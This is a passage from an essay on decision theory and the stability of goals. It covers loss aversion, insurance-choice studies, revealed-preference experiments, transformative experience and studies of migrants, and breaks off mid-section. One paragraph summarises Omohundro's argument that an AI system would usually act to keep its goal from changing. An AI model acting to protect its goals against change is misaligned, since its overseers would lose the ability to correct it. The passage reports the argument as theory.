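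Cox and Sadiraj seem right that the axioms don't specify what the outcomes have to be, but Wakker's point matters more for assigning a goal. One utility function can rationalise both of the woman's choices if it ranks changes rather than final states. To use it, an observer has to know what she takes as her starting point, which can depend on how someone words the offer. The theory is only worth testing if researchers fix that starting point in advance, as with a driver's target level of risk.

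Wakker also discusses probability weighting, which can explain a refusal without changing the person's goal. It means giving a known probability more or less influence on a choice than its numerical value warrants. Studies have found that people typically treat an even chance of the better prize as if it were about 0.42. At that weight, the bet to lose $100 or gain $110 scores 0.42 × 110 − 0.58 × 100 = −11.8, even if every dollar has the same value. A person who refuses it might want only more money but mishandle the odds, or she might be loss averse and specifically want to avoid losing. We can't tell which is true from her refusal alone.

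### A test with 77 students

In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam to separate the two explanations. They asked the students whether they would accept a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and gaining €11, and 88% said no.

The researchers also corrected for probability weighting. From earlier choices, they had worked out the chance of winning that each student treated as one half, which averaged 0.63. They then offered each student the €10 bet again with that chance of winning. If underweighting the chance of a good outcome fully explained the refusals, most students should now have accepted, but 74% still refused.

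This correction assumes that people weight probabilities the same way for gains and losses, and other studies suggest they don't. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore measured the chance at which a gain and a loss carried equal weight for each student. It averaged 0.52, so little correction was needed, and 87% of the students refused the bet at that chance. The curvature of utility over wealth didn't explain the refusals either, since the students' utility was close to a straight line over such small sums, and losses counted about twice as much as gains.

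All this supports loss aversion by ruling out rival explanations. A more direct test used two offers with the same final payments, like those made to the woman with $10,000. In one, students heard that they would receive an extra €11, then chose between no change and a bet to lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, they heard that they would receive an extra €1, then chose between €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing. In both, a student who played safe would end up with €11, and one who gambled would end up with €1 or €22, with the same chances of winning. Yet 78% played safe when the offer was worded to include a loss, and only 62% when it wasn't.

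Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence explains Rabin's paradox and that probability weighting plays no part. The direct comparison gives weaker support than that conclusion implies. The difference of 16 percentage points amounts to about 12 students and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). A bigger problem is that 62% played safe even when nobody could lose anything. The researchers suggest that probability weighting still makes people cautious about gains, and that some students may have taken the certain €10 as their starting point, so that getting nothing felt like a loss. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the second shows how hard it is to specify a person's starting point in advance.

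The result still counts against a single goal defined over money. At least some of these students would pick a different final payment depending on whether the experimenter described part of it as a gift or as something they might lose. If this difference reflects what they want, they want something besides money. Otherwise it is a mistake, and the utility function that best predicts their choices is not the one they would want an adviser to use.

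### Insurance at home and at work

We may not learn much from small laboratory bets about decisions that people take seriously. Insurance is a better test, because the same household has to decide how much risk to bear in several areas of life.

Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim on its home insurance this year and a 5% chance of making one on its car insurance. It pays $25 to lower its home deductible, the part of a claim it must cover itself, from $500 to $250, but declines to pay $15 for the same reduction on its car policy. Each reduction would save it $12.50 on average. If the household cares only about its final wealth, the two reductions are the same product, yet it bought the more expensive one and declined the cheaper one.

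Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether one attitude to risk could explain the deductibles that each household chose for its car and home insurance. They estimated how often each household would make a claim on each policy, and rejected the hypothesis that a single attitude explained all its choices. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

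The test assumes that households know their own claim rates. If the made-up household believed it had a 10% chance of a claim on its home, the $25 would be a fair price and its choices would be consistent. As with drivers, a mistaken belief can look like a different attitude to risk.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, avoided some of these assumptions by asking the easier question of whether people who are more cautious than their colleagues in one area are also more cautious in others. They studied 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. Each employee chose a level of cover for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and decided how much of a retirement account to put into low-risk funds. Most of these choices were recent because Alcoa had introduced a new set of benefits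 in 2004. The researchers ranked the options in each area from most to least risky.

They then measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 if employees come in the same order in both areas and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
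| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Health and retirement account | 0.06 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.19 |

Almost all the correlations are too large to be due to chance, so the employees' choices have something in common. Poor health, which would make a person want more cover of every kind, seems to explain only a small part of this. When the researchers controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims, the average correlation in one version of the analysis fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. An employee's other insurance choices also predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as age, sex, income and other personal details did.

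These correlations are still fairly weak. With a correlation of 0.19, an employee's rank in one area accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks in another. Choices about the retirement account were almost unrelated to the others, although the link was somewhat stronger among older and better-paid employees. One interpretation is that these employees make fewer mistakes, so their choices reflect their attitudes more closely.

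The agreement among the insurance choices may also partly reflect how employees made them. Alcoa listed all five kinds of insurance on one worksheet, and for each kind more than half of the employees picked the most generous option. Someone who picks the most generous option every time will look consistently cautious, even without having thought about risk. Leaving out people who might just have accepted the defaults made little difference to the agreement, but some of the remaining employees may still have picked the most generous options out of habit.

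Einav and colleagues also asked how many employees' choices could fit a single degree of risk aversion across all six areas. Just over 30% could. This figure overstates the support for a single goal, because the researchers allowed the general level of caution to differ between areas, as long as it differed by the same amount for everyone. Employees could all count as consistent even if every one of them was far more careful about dental bills than about retirement savings.

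Rabin's argument implies that people who are cautious about small losses because of the curve of their utility over wealth should be extremely cautious about large ones, so households that are more cautious than others about small sums should also be more cautious about large sums. In *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (2018), Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu compared the deductibles households chose on three kinds of property insurance with the upper limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance, which pays when a household has harmed someone else. The ranking of households by caution was stable between choices with similar stakes, but not between choices with very different stakes.

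Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to account for the result, although they were a natural explanation, since households short of cash dread a small bill and have few assets for anyone to sue them for. The result fits better with caution about small sums and caution about large ones having separate sources, such as a dislike of losing in the first case and a fear of ruin in the second. One person can have both motives, and a sufficiently complicated utility function can include both. But we can't measure a person's caution from her choice of deductible and use it to predict how she will insure against a lawsuit.

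### Fifty choices by each person

The evidence so far concerns particular kinds of utility function. A more basic question is whether any utility function at all fits a person's choices. To answer it, researchers need many choices by the same person, made close together so that preferences have little time to change.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people made 50 choices each. For each choice, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round. Subjects knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of paying out and that the other two had a 2/3 chance between them, but not how that 2/3 was split.

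A simplified example with two accounts shows how such choices can conflict. A subject has $100 in each round. In the first round, tokens in account X cost $1 and tokens in account Y cost $2, and she buys 20 X and 40 Y. In the second round the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 X and 20 Y. Each time, the other combination would have cost only $80. Her first choice implies that she prefers the first combination, and her second choice implies the opposite. No utility function that increases with the number of tokens can rationalise both choices. Conversely, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices contain no cycles of this kind, some increasing utility function rationalises all of them.

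People make mistakes when choosing 50 times on a screen, so the researchers also scored how consistent each subject was. A score of 1 means perfect consistency. In the example, the conflict disappears if we ignore alternatives that cost 80% of the budget or more, so the subject scores 0.8.

Dembo and colleagues applied four tests, each stricter than the one before. The first requires only an increasing utility function. The second also requires the subject to treat the two accounts with unknown chances alike, and to prefer a 2/3 chance of the larger of two sums to a 1/3 chance of it. The third requires her to treat all three accounts alike, as she should if she thinks each has a 1/3 chance. The fourth requires her to maximise expected utility with those chances.

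| What the subject's choices must fit | Perfect scores, out of 154 | Scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 20 | 75% to 90% |
| The two unknown chances treated alike | 1 | 68.2% |
| All three chances treated as equal | 0 | 44.8% |
| Expected utility | 0 | 28.6% |

In the middle column, 134 of the 154 subjects failed the test for having a single goal, even within one sitting, and all 154 failed the test for maximising expected utility. These tests are strict, because one careless click is enough to fail. The median subject scored 0.964 on the first test, so a utility function described her choices to within about 4% of her budget. Most subjects behaved roughly as if they had a goal for this task, though for many of them it was not maximising expected utility.

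The gap between the second and third tests comes from a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose the account with the known chance costs more than one uncertain account and less than the other, and a subject still puts the most tokens into it. If she uses fixed probabilities, she must think the cheaper uncertain account has less than a 1/3 chance. If the prices of the two uncertain accounts are then swapped and she does the same again, she must think the other one also has less than a 1/3 chance. She can't consistently believe both, because she knows the two chances add up to 2/3.

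Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. It rules out expected utility but not a single goal. Neither of her two combinations was affordable when she chose the other, so her choices don't conflict, and one utility function over the amounts in the three accounts can rationalise both. But we can't split that function into what she wants and how likely she thinks each outcome is.

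Some individuals' choices fit expected utility very well. One subject put nearly everything into the cheapest account each time, as someone who cared only about the average payment would, and scored 0.994 on the fourth test. Another split the tokens almost equally, as someone who can't bear any risk would, and scored 0.965. A third kept the two uncertain accounts nearly equal but treated the known one differently, and scored 0.943 on the first test but only 0.660 on the fourth.

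The unknown odds did not cause people's inconsistency. In an otherwise identical experiment, 168 other subjects knew that each account had a 1/3 chance, and the two groups' scores on the first and fourth tests did not differ significantly. But both experiments involved only one kind of decision on one screen, so a subject who scored 0.96 could still make insurance choices that are inconsistent with each other, as many people do.

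No single alternative to expected utility fitted every subject either. Dembo and colleagues compared a simple model of ambiguity aversion with the weaker requirement that a subject treat all three chances as equal. The model fitted 66 subjects better, the requirement fitted 69 better, and the two fitted the remaining 19 equally well.

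## Choosing to become a different person by moving

Someone who makes 50 choices in one sitting of an experiment has little time to change what she wants. Moving to another city is a single choice, but its effects last for decades, and in that time she may come to rank things differently than she did when she chose to move.

Many moves raise no such difficulty. An engineer who moves to Sydney for higher pay and more sun is serving goals she already has. She can assign utilities to the salary, the weather and the friends she would leave behind, and go if Sydney scores higher. Ten years later she may care more about surfing and less about those friends, but that change is a side effect that played no part in her decision.

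The mover who hopes to become a different person wants the change itself. She thinks she is timid and incurious, and she hopes that in Sydney she will come to want things she doesn't want now. If both women knew that the move would leave their tastes and ambitions as they are, the engineer would still go, but the mover would stay at home.

Someone who moves to find out whether she likes big cities need not change her goal, because she wants a life she enjoys and doesn't know where to find it. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish between preference changes that happen because a person learns something and fundamental changes, which can't be explained by new information about what the person already wanted. Someone who moves to become a different person hopes for a fundamental change, though economists who follow George Stigler and Gary Becker would try to explain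 it by tastes that stayed the same.

### Why someone with a fixed goal would protect it

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a goal would usually try to keep that goal from changing. The system evaluates every option, including adopting a different goal, by the goal it has now.

The same argument applies to people. Suppose a woman's only goal is to spend as much time as she can with her family, and she expects that moving would make her care about her career instead. After the move, she would skip family visits to work late, which is a loss by her current goal. Her later delight in her career wouldn't offset this loss, because career success isn't part of that goal. She should therefore stay where she is and avoid anything else that might change her goal. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that refers to itself,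 but the reasoning holds for most goals.

Some people do protect their values this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears he may then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

Other people want their values to change. Some have children even though parenthood doesn't appeal to them much now, because they expect it to change what they value and they want that change. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would usually count that change as a reason against having children.

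Such people may still have a fixed goal. A man who can't afford the wine he likes might try to learn to like cheaper wine because he wants to be content. If he succeeds, his taste in wine changes but his goal of being content stays the same. The mover may also have a deeper goal of this sort. If so, we need to say what it is and check that it explains her choice.

### What the mover can't know before she goes

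The philosopher L. A. Paul drew wide attention to such choices with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. A transformative experience, as she defines it, teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they value. Moving to a new country is a common example, along with having a child, changing career and going to war.

To choose by expected utility, the mover would list the possible outcomes and give each a utility. If all that matters is whether she keeps a job and whether she has close friends, there are four possible outcomes at home and four in Sydney, so she needs eight utilities. Paul argues that she can't assign the four for Sydney, because they depend heavily on what it would be like to live there. People ordinarily judge this by imagining themselves in the situation, and Paul thinks imagination fails when the experience is unlike any they have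 had.

Even if she knew the missing utilities, she would face Paul's other problem, which is that the move may change her preferences. She may have one set of utilities when she makes the choice and another once she has settled in Sydney, and expected utility theory doesn't specify which set to use.

Critics have mostly disputed the claim about ignorance. Villiger (2024) writes in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate, that they have probably objected most to Paul's view that the mover must imagine the new life for herself. People who have already moved can tell her how they find it. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, suggests that she treat her own future utility as another uncertain fact about the world. If 70% of people like her came to value life in Sydney at 9 and the other 30% at 2, she can use an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

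Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports would be inauthentic, much like deferring to a social group whose values one doesn't share. Pettigrew replies that he would disregard a survey if he learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in every other area of life. He consults them to learn about himself, not to follow the majority. This seems a good answer, but it makes the choice of respondents very important. For example, a survey of emigrants living in Sydney would miss everyone who hated the city and went home.

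There is also some evidence that transformative experiences are no harder to predict than others. Strohmaier and Messerli report an analysis, by Messerli and a colleague, of how well people predict the way an experience will affect their happiness. People were wrong at about the same rate whether or not the experience was transformative. This counts against the contrast Paul draws, but it should give little reassurance to someone considering a move, because people may be bad at predicting both kinds of experience.

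Sometimes she can decide without knowing what the new life would be like. Strohmaier and Messerli give an example about having a child, which we can adapt to a move. Suppose her partner's wishes count for 40% of the decision, money for 35%, and the experience of living in Sydney for 25%. Her partner is wholly in favour, which adds 0.4 to moving and nothing to staying. The two options are equal on money, so each gets half of 0.35. Moving then has 0.575 and staying has 0.175. Even if the 0.25 for living in Sydney all went to staying, its total would be 0.425, still less than moving's.

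The method works here because the known considerations favour moving by 0.4 and only 0.25 is still in doubt. But someone who moves for the sake of the new life will give that life most of the weight, and if its share is more than half, the known considerations can never be enough to decide the matter.

### Moving in order to find out

Paul's own answer is that the mover should ask whether she wants to find out who she would become in Sydney. She can answer that question even though she can't tell whether she would enjoy being that person. It is rational for her to go if she values the discovery for its own sake, and to stay if she would prefer not to find out.

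The proposal suits moving better than Paul's main example, having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who becomes a parent to discover who she will be shows little concern for the child. A single woman who moves to Sydney may not owe anyone much of an explanation. The proposal would also explain why she welcomes a change in her values, since that change is part of what she wants to discover.

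Even so, other philosophers have mostly rejected Paul's proposal. She had argued that the unknown experience of a new life might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the person knows about. Villiger argues that, if so, it might outweigh the value of discovery too. Strohmaier and Messerli add that the proposal conflicts with Paul's own view that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcomes, because the mover can want to discover her future self without imagining anything about that self.

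The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between Sydney and Buenos Aires. Both cities would change her in ways she can't foresee, so she would make a discovery either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard raises this objection and offers an account of aspiration as an alternative to the proposal. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value she only dimly understands, like someone who wants to appreciate wine but can't yet taste what makes it good. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and directed at a future good the aspirant doesn't yet understand.

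If the mover hopes to become a tango dancer, she has a reason to prefer Buenos Aires. She may sit through long evenings of music that bores her, which makes little sense given her present tastes but is sensible if she is trying to change them. However, aspiration does not supply a utility. She still has to compare a love of tango she only half understands with friendships whose value she knows well, and it is unclear how much the half-understood value should count. The account is also of little use for a mover who wants to stop being who she is but has no idea what she would like to become.

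Aspirants usually change gradually, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) thought people should deliberately make such changes gradual. She wrote about what she called big decisions, which change a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) gives emigration as an example. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make a big decision rationally, in the sense of finding the best option, but she thought people could still make one reasonably. They could soften the break with their old life and keep the option of returning to it. A couple unsure about marriage, for example, might live together first.

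Someone considering a move to Sydney could rent a room there for six months and keep her flat at home. This is sensible, and a prospective parent has no equivalent trial. But it doesn't settle which values she should use to decide whether to stay. After six months she may have changed enough to want to, even if the idea would have horrified her before she left. Each step can be reasonable by the values she has when she takes it, and the steps together can still lead to a life she would originally have refused.

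### Averaging the selves

When a person's present and future values conflict, Pettigrew counts both. He treats the person at different times like a group whose members disagree, and takes a weighted average of their utilities.

Suppose staying at home is worth 6 to the mover now, and would still be worth 6 to her later if she stayed. By her present tastes, moving is worth only 3, because she would lose her friends and live among people whose interests bore her. If she does move, she will come to value her new life at 9. Let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on whichever later self she becomes. Then the overall utilities are

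Staying: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Moving: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Moving is the better choice if 9 − 6w is greater than 6, which means w is below 0.5. The person deciding should therefore move only if her future self counts for more than her present self.

We can include her uncertainty about Sydney in the same sum. If she has a 70% chance of coming to value it at 9 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 2, we replace the 9 with 6.9. Moving then scores higher only if w is below about 0.23.

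The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks she should use only her current utilities, which means setting w to 1. She then stays, because 6 is more than 3. One argument for this view is that a sensible person's present preferences already allow for what she will want later, as when she saves for retirement. Giving her later self a separate weight would count those wants twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes oppose their future selves. A man who values work might deliberately save less so that his older self can't afford to retire and go fishing. He has considered his future preferences, but his present ones still conflict with them.

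### Whether a 9 means the same to both selves

The calculation uses the moved self's 9 without adjusting it. If we halve it to 4.5, moving is worth 3w + 4.5(1 − w) = 4.5 − 1.5w, which is less than 6 whatever w is.

| Weight on the present self | Staying | Moving, if the new life is worth 9 | Moving, if it is worth 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 3.75 |
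| 0.8 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The woman who values her new life at 4.5 could be exactly the same woman as the one who values it at 9, and like it no less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the zero point or unit of a utility function. If we halve every utility the moved self assigns, she will still make all the same choices in Sydney. The same is true if we subtract 4 from all her utilities, which would put her new life at 5, and staying would again win at every weight. So we can't tell from watching how she lives in Sydney whether to write 9, 5 or 4.5.

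The average therefore makes sense only if the selves share a scale. Paul and Pettigrew encountered a version of this problem in the comments on *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. Paul described a happily childless woman whose values would reverse if she had a child. Pettigrew assigned 1 to being childless and −1 to parenthood, with the values swapped if she became a parent. He replied that his theory would make her indifferent, since she would value her life at 1 either way. But if parenthood would be worth 2 to her as a parent, his theory implies that she should have the child.

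Paul found this disturbing, because it implies that a woman who doesn't want children should replace herself with someone who does. Pettigrew thought the result was right. But we can't take either side until we know that the parent's 2 really is twice the childless woman's 1, and rescaling one woman's utilities would remove the difference.

Pettigrew proposes "matching intervals" to put the selves on one scale. Suppose a week of toothache is equally bad for the mover before and after she moves. If it lowers the present self's utility by 2 and the moved self's by 4, the moved self's numbers should be halved, so her 9 becomes 4.5. We would still need an outcome that both selves value equally to line up their zero points.

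All this assumes that something matters equally to both selves, which is hard to check because the mover can't feel both toothaches side by side. Pettigrew argues that comparing one's own selves is at least easier than comparing different people, because a person has more insight into her own past mind than into anyone else's. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that memory is a poor guide to how much we used to value things. And when the mover is deciding, she most needs to understand her future self, which she can't do from memory.

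### How much the future self should count

Even with a common scale, the mover would still have to decide how much weight to give each of her past, present and future selves. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew sets few strict limits on these weights, but he suggests giving more to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, whether by shared memories and beliefs or by similar values. Past selves count too, partly because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. If the mover spent years saving for a house near her parents, that gives her some reason to stay.

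Weighting selves by how similar their values are weakens the case for moving the more the move would change the mover's values. This is awkward, because she wants the move to change them. Suppose a mild change would leave w at 0.4, while a thorough one would raise it to 0.7. If the new life is worth 9 in both cases, moving scores 6.6 after a mild change and 4.8 after a thorough one, against 6 for staying.

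Pettigrew worried that such weights would make people chauvinistic about their current values, but he also saw why someone might want them. For example, a left-wing voter who expects to drift to the right may not want her future opinions to influence how she votes today.

In his 2014 post, Pettigrew tried to deal with this by distinguishing between kinds of value. He thought that someone booking a holiday for 20 years' time should consider only the tastes she will have then, but that if she is choosing her country's immigration policy for that date, she should go by her present moral views. His closest case to the mover's is someone who would have to give up a friendship to take a dream job abroad. He thinks both her present and future values matter in this case, and that a set of values should count for more the longer she will hold it.

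If every year counts equally, and the mover will live for 50 years and keep her present values for only the first, then w, the weight on those values, is 0.02 and the average strongly favours moving. If the weights depend on similarity of values, w might be 0.7 and she should stay. Pettigrew appeals to what is reasonable to narrow the range, which can include moral considerations such as whether she would be selling out. She may be right to consider these, but if the weights depend on them, she can't use the average to decide until she has settled what she owes to her past and future selves.

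The same freedom makes it hard to infer a single goal from her choice. If she moves, she may give her present self a weight of 0.3 and expect to value the new life at 9, or give her present self a weight of 0.6 and expect to value it at 11. She may also ignore her future self's utilities and move only out of curiosity.

Paul's more basic objection is that the method treats future selves as other people. Members of a group can average their preferences without becoming one another, but the mover has to live as the woman she is being asked to represent. She can reasonably care about that in a way that a fair-minded committee member would not.

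### The risk of changing one's values

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, questions the utilities themselves. Pettigrew measures them by using von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. To find out what moving is worth to the mover, we would ask which gamble she finds exactly as good as a guaranteed settled life in Sydney.

The guarantee removes risks that may matter to her. When she boards the plane, she could lose old friends and come to hold values she now dislikes. Randell compares this with mountaineering, where danger is part of what makes the climb worthwhile, even though no climber wants to break a leg. If we ask a climber how much she would value standing on the summit with no chance of failure, we are asking about a different experience.

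The risk could make moving less or more attractive to the mover. Suppose the danger of becoming someone she would despise lowers the present value of moving from 3 to 1. Moving is then the better choice only if w is below 0.375. If instead the risk makes the move feel like an adventure and raises its value to 4, moving is the better choice whenever w is below 0.6. Measuring her utility for a guaranteed new life would miss both effects.

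We could try to fix the measurement by describing the outcome as "living in Sydney after having risked a change of values". Randell objects that this still asks the mover to suppose that she is certain to face particular risks, or certain to overcome them. Redescribing outcomes in this way can also make almost any behaviour look consistent, so we would need some support for the description besides the choice it is meant to explain. Randell's argument is most convincing for people who say beforehand that the danger attracts or repels them. It is less convincing for someone who marries a partner of many years, and Randell accepts that not all transformative choices are risky in this way.

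### Whether a wish to grow restores a single goal

The mover might reply that her one goal all along has been to grow. This is a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants to take a drug but also wants not to want it. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that a person facing a big decision should consult such preferences and ask who she would prefer to become.

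The reply can explain why the mover leaves even though, by her ordinary tastes, she values staying at 6 and moving at 3. If growing is worth more than 3 points to her and she can only do it by leaving, her present utilities favour moving, without counting those of her future self. The reply also removes the conflict with Omohundro's argument. Her ordinary tastes are means to an end, like the taste in wine of the man who wants to be content, so she can give them up without giving up her goal. We can test this explanation, because someone who wants to grow should turn down a move that would make her happy and complacent.

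But "growth" doesn't specify what she should grow into. She might become an ambitious banker in Sydney or a dancer who is indifferent to money in Buenos Aires, and in either case she could say that she had grown. To choose between the cities, she needs a view about which of these people it would be better to be, and that view makes up most of her goal. If we decide what counts as growth only after seeing how she turned out, any outcome will fit, just as any accident record fits the claim that a driver has a target level of risk if that target can change.

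*Choosing to be changed* makes the higher-order wish more specific by looking to a person's practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments she endorses. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in Syria. She doesn't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go. The account works well for Julia because her move would express who she already is. It is less useful to someone who wants to move to get away from most of her commitments.

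It is also unclear why a higher-order wish should overrule an ordinary one. Satisfying a higher-order wish can leave a person worse off, even though we naturally side with the part of the addict that wants to be free of the drug. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a woman who wants to want motherhood, has a child, and is then miserable. They cite evidence that parents' life satisfaction falls on average and stays below its earlier level for several years. Motherhood may not even give her a life she finds meaningful.

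Higher-order wishes can also change. Pettigrew observes that someone who now values friends above family may also approve of that ranking. If she adopts a child and comes to put family first, she will probably approve of that instead. We could look for a third-order preference to decide between her two second-order ones, but it might change as well. The mover may still wish to grow when she arrives in Sydney, then lose that wish once she has a house and a job she likes. Growth would then no longer be her goal, even though it was when she left.

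Even a lifelong wish to grow would leave most of her behaviour unexplained. The banker and the dancer might both have that wish, so to predict whether she will spend Sunday at the office or at the beach, we need to know what she currently likes. She could learn from surveys how many movers are glad they went, but they would be answering as the people they had become, and their gladness wouldn't show that they had grown by the standard they held when they left.

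## What studies of people who move have found

Someone considering a move can ask people who have moved whether they are glad they went. She would also like to know whether the move affected them as they expected, whether it changed what they care about, and whether being glad now means they chose well. Researchers have some evidence on each question, but much of it compares people who moved with people who stayed, and the two groups may have differed before the move.

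### Imagining life in California

For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in Southern California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others guessed how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives. After adjusting for the students' backgrounds, the Californians' average was only 0.01 points higher. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64 points.

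The students were right about the weather. Californians rated their winters 4 points higher than Midwesterners did, but the difference hardly seemed to affect how people rated their lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call the students' mistake a focusing illusion. Someone comparing two places thinks about the differences between them, while someone who lives in one mostly thinks about other things, such as work and friends. In line with this, students rated climate as slightly more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to that of someone in their own.

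The economics website Econlib (2010) published a simpler explanation of why students in the two regions were equally satisfied. Pleasant places cost more to live in, and house prices rise until the extra cost cancels out the extra pleasure for someone undecided between a pleasant place and a cheaper one. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the students predicted a gap. If they forgot about the higher rent, they were still focusing on the sunshine. Californian students were also about as satisfied with their finances as Midwestern students, although few students buy houses.

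Schkade and Kahneman's students made predictions about someone similar to themselves, not about their own lives, and the study did not follow anyone through a move. An engineer who moves to Sydney partly for the sun may therefore judge her own case better than these students judged other people's. Getting to know people who live there might also help. In a smaller survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% for a bad mood and 53% for a good one.

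### Expecting to stay the same

The woman who moves to become a different person expects her values to change, but most people seem to expect much less change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. People of all ages reported a lot of past change and predicted relatively little future change. If 40-year-olds are right about how much they have changed since they were 30, 30-year-olds probably underestimate how much they will change by 40. Quoidbach and colleagues also found that people would overpay for future chances to enjoy the things they like now.

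The 40-year-olds might instead be misremembering how much they changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on how much anyone had actually changed.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which the writer Berreby reported. Suppose a man has a 30% chance of replacing each of five favourites over the next ten years: a food, a band, a hobby, a friend and a holiday destination. His best guess about each is that it will stay the same. But if the changes are independent, he has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of replacing at least one, and on average he will replace 1.5. He can therefore expect to change in some way without predicting any particular change, and he will probably look back on more changes than he predicted, even though he made no mistake. Berreby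 notes that only one of the studies, on personality, asked people to compare like with like.

These objections weaken the evidence that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, but people may still do so, and that matters for anyone thinking of staying at home. In the earlier example, staying was worth 6 to the mover now and would still be worth 6 later. If she would have changed at home too, the later 6 is a guess. She is then choosing between two future selves, and both may have different values from her present ones.

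### Leaving the decision to chance

A promotion may lead a woman to move and also make her happier. Comparing her with people who stayed would then make moving look better than it is. Researchers avoid this problem if the choice of who moves is random.

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, then asked people two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were. The people who got heads should have been the same on average as those who got tails. If the heads group was happier later, the likely reason is that more of them had made the change they were considering. Levitt therefore estimated the effect of a change by dividing the difference in average happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share of each group that had made the change.

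Across important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, getting heads on a coin toss raised the share of people who made the change by 11 percentage points. Six months later, making the change had raised happiness by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. Levitt argues that this conflicts with expected utility theory, since people who are undecided should do equally well either way. But he assumes that happiness was their goal. Someone might stay in a job for the sake of her patients even though she knows she would be happier elsewhere.

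Moving was one of these important decisions, but the coin had almost no influence on it in the first two months. There were 762 tosses about whether to move, and 479 of these people answered the two-month survey. Those who got heads were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to have moved. They were also roughly 0.2 points happier, and dividing 0.2 by 0.004 gives an estimated effect of moving on happiness of over 50 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of almost 900 points either way. After six months the coin had shifted moving by 8.7 percentage points, and the estimated effect on happiness was 3.2 points, with a 95% range from about −2.3 to 8.6. Of the individual decisions, only quitting a job and ending a relationship had clear effects at six months, so it would be a mistake to assume that moving has the same benefits as important decisions in general.

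People who moved reported being about 0.8 points happier than people who stayed, but this is only a correlation. In Levitt's sample, people who made changes were younger, poorer and less likely to be married than those who didn't, and they may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The participants were also unusual, since Levitt recruited most of them through social media linked to Freakonomics, his blog and podcast, and all were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide.

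A lottery in Tonga gives much better evidence. Since 2002, New Zealand has admitted an extra 250 Tongans a year, chosen by random ballot from those who apply. About one applicant in ten won from 2002 to 2005, and winners then had six months to find a job offer in New Zealand. Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *Miserable Migrants?*, interviewed 101 households that had moved, 124 that had lost the ballot, and 29 that had won but were still in Tonga. In 2008 they interviewed 89, 75 and 21 of these households again.

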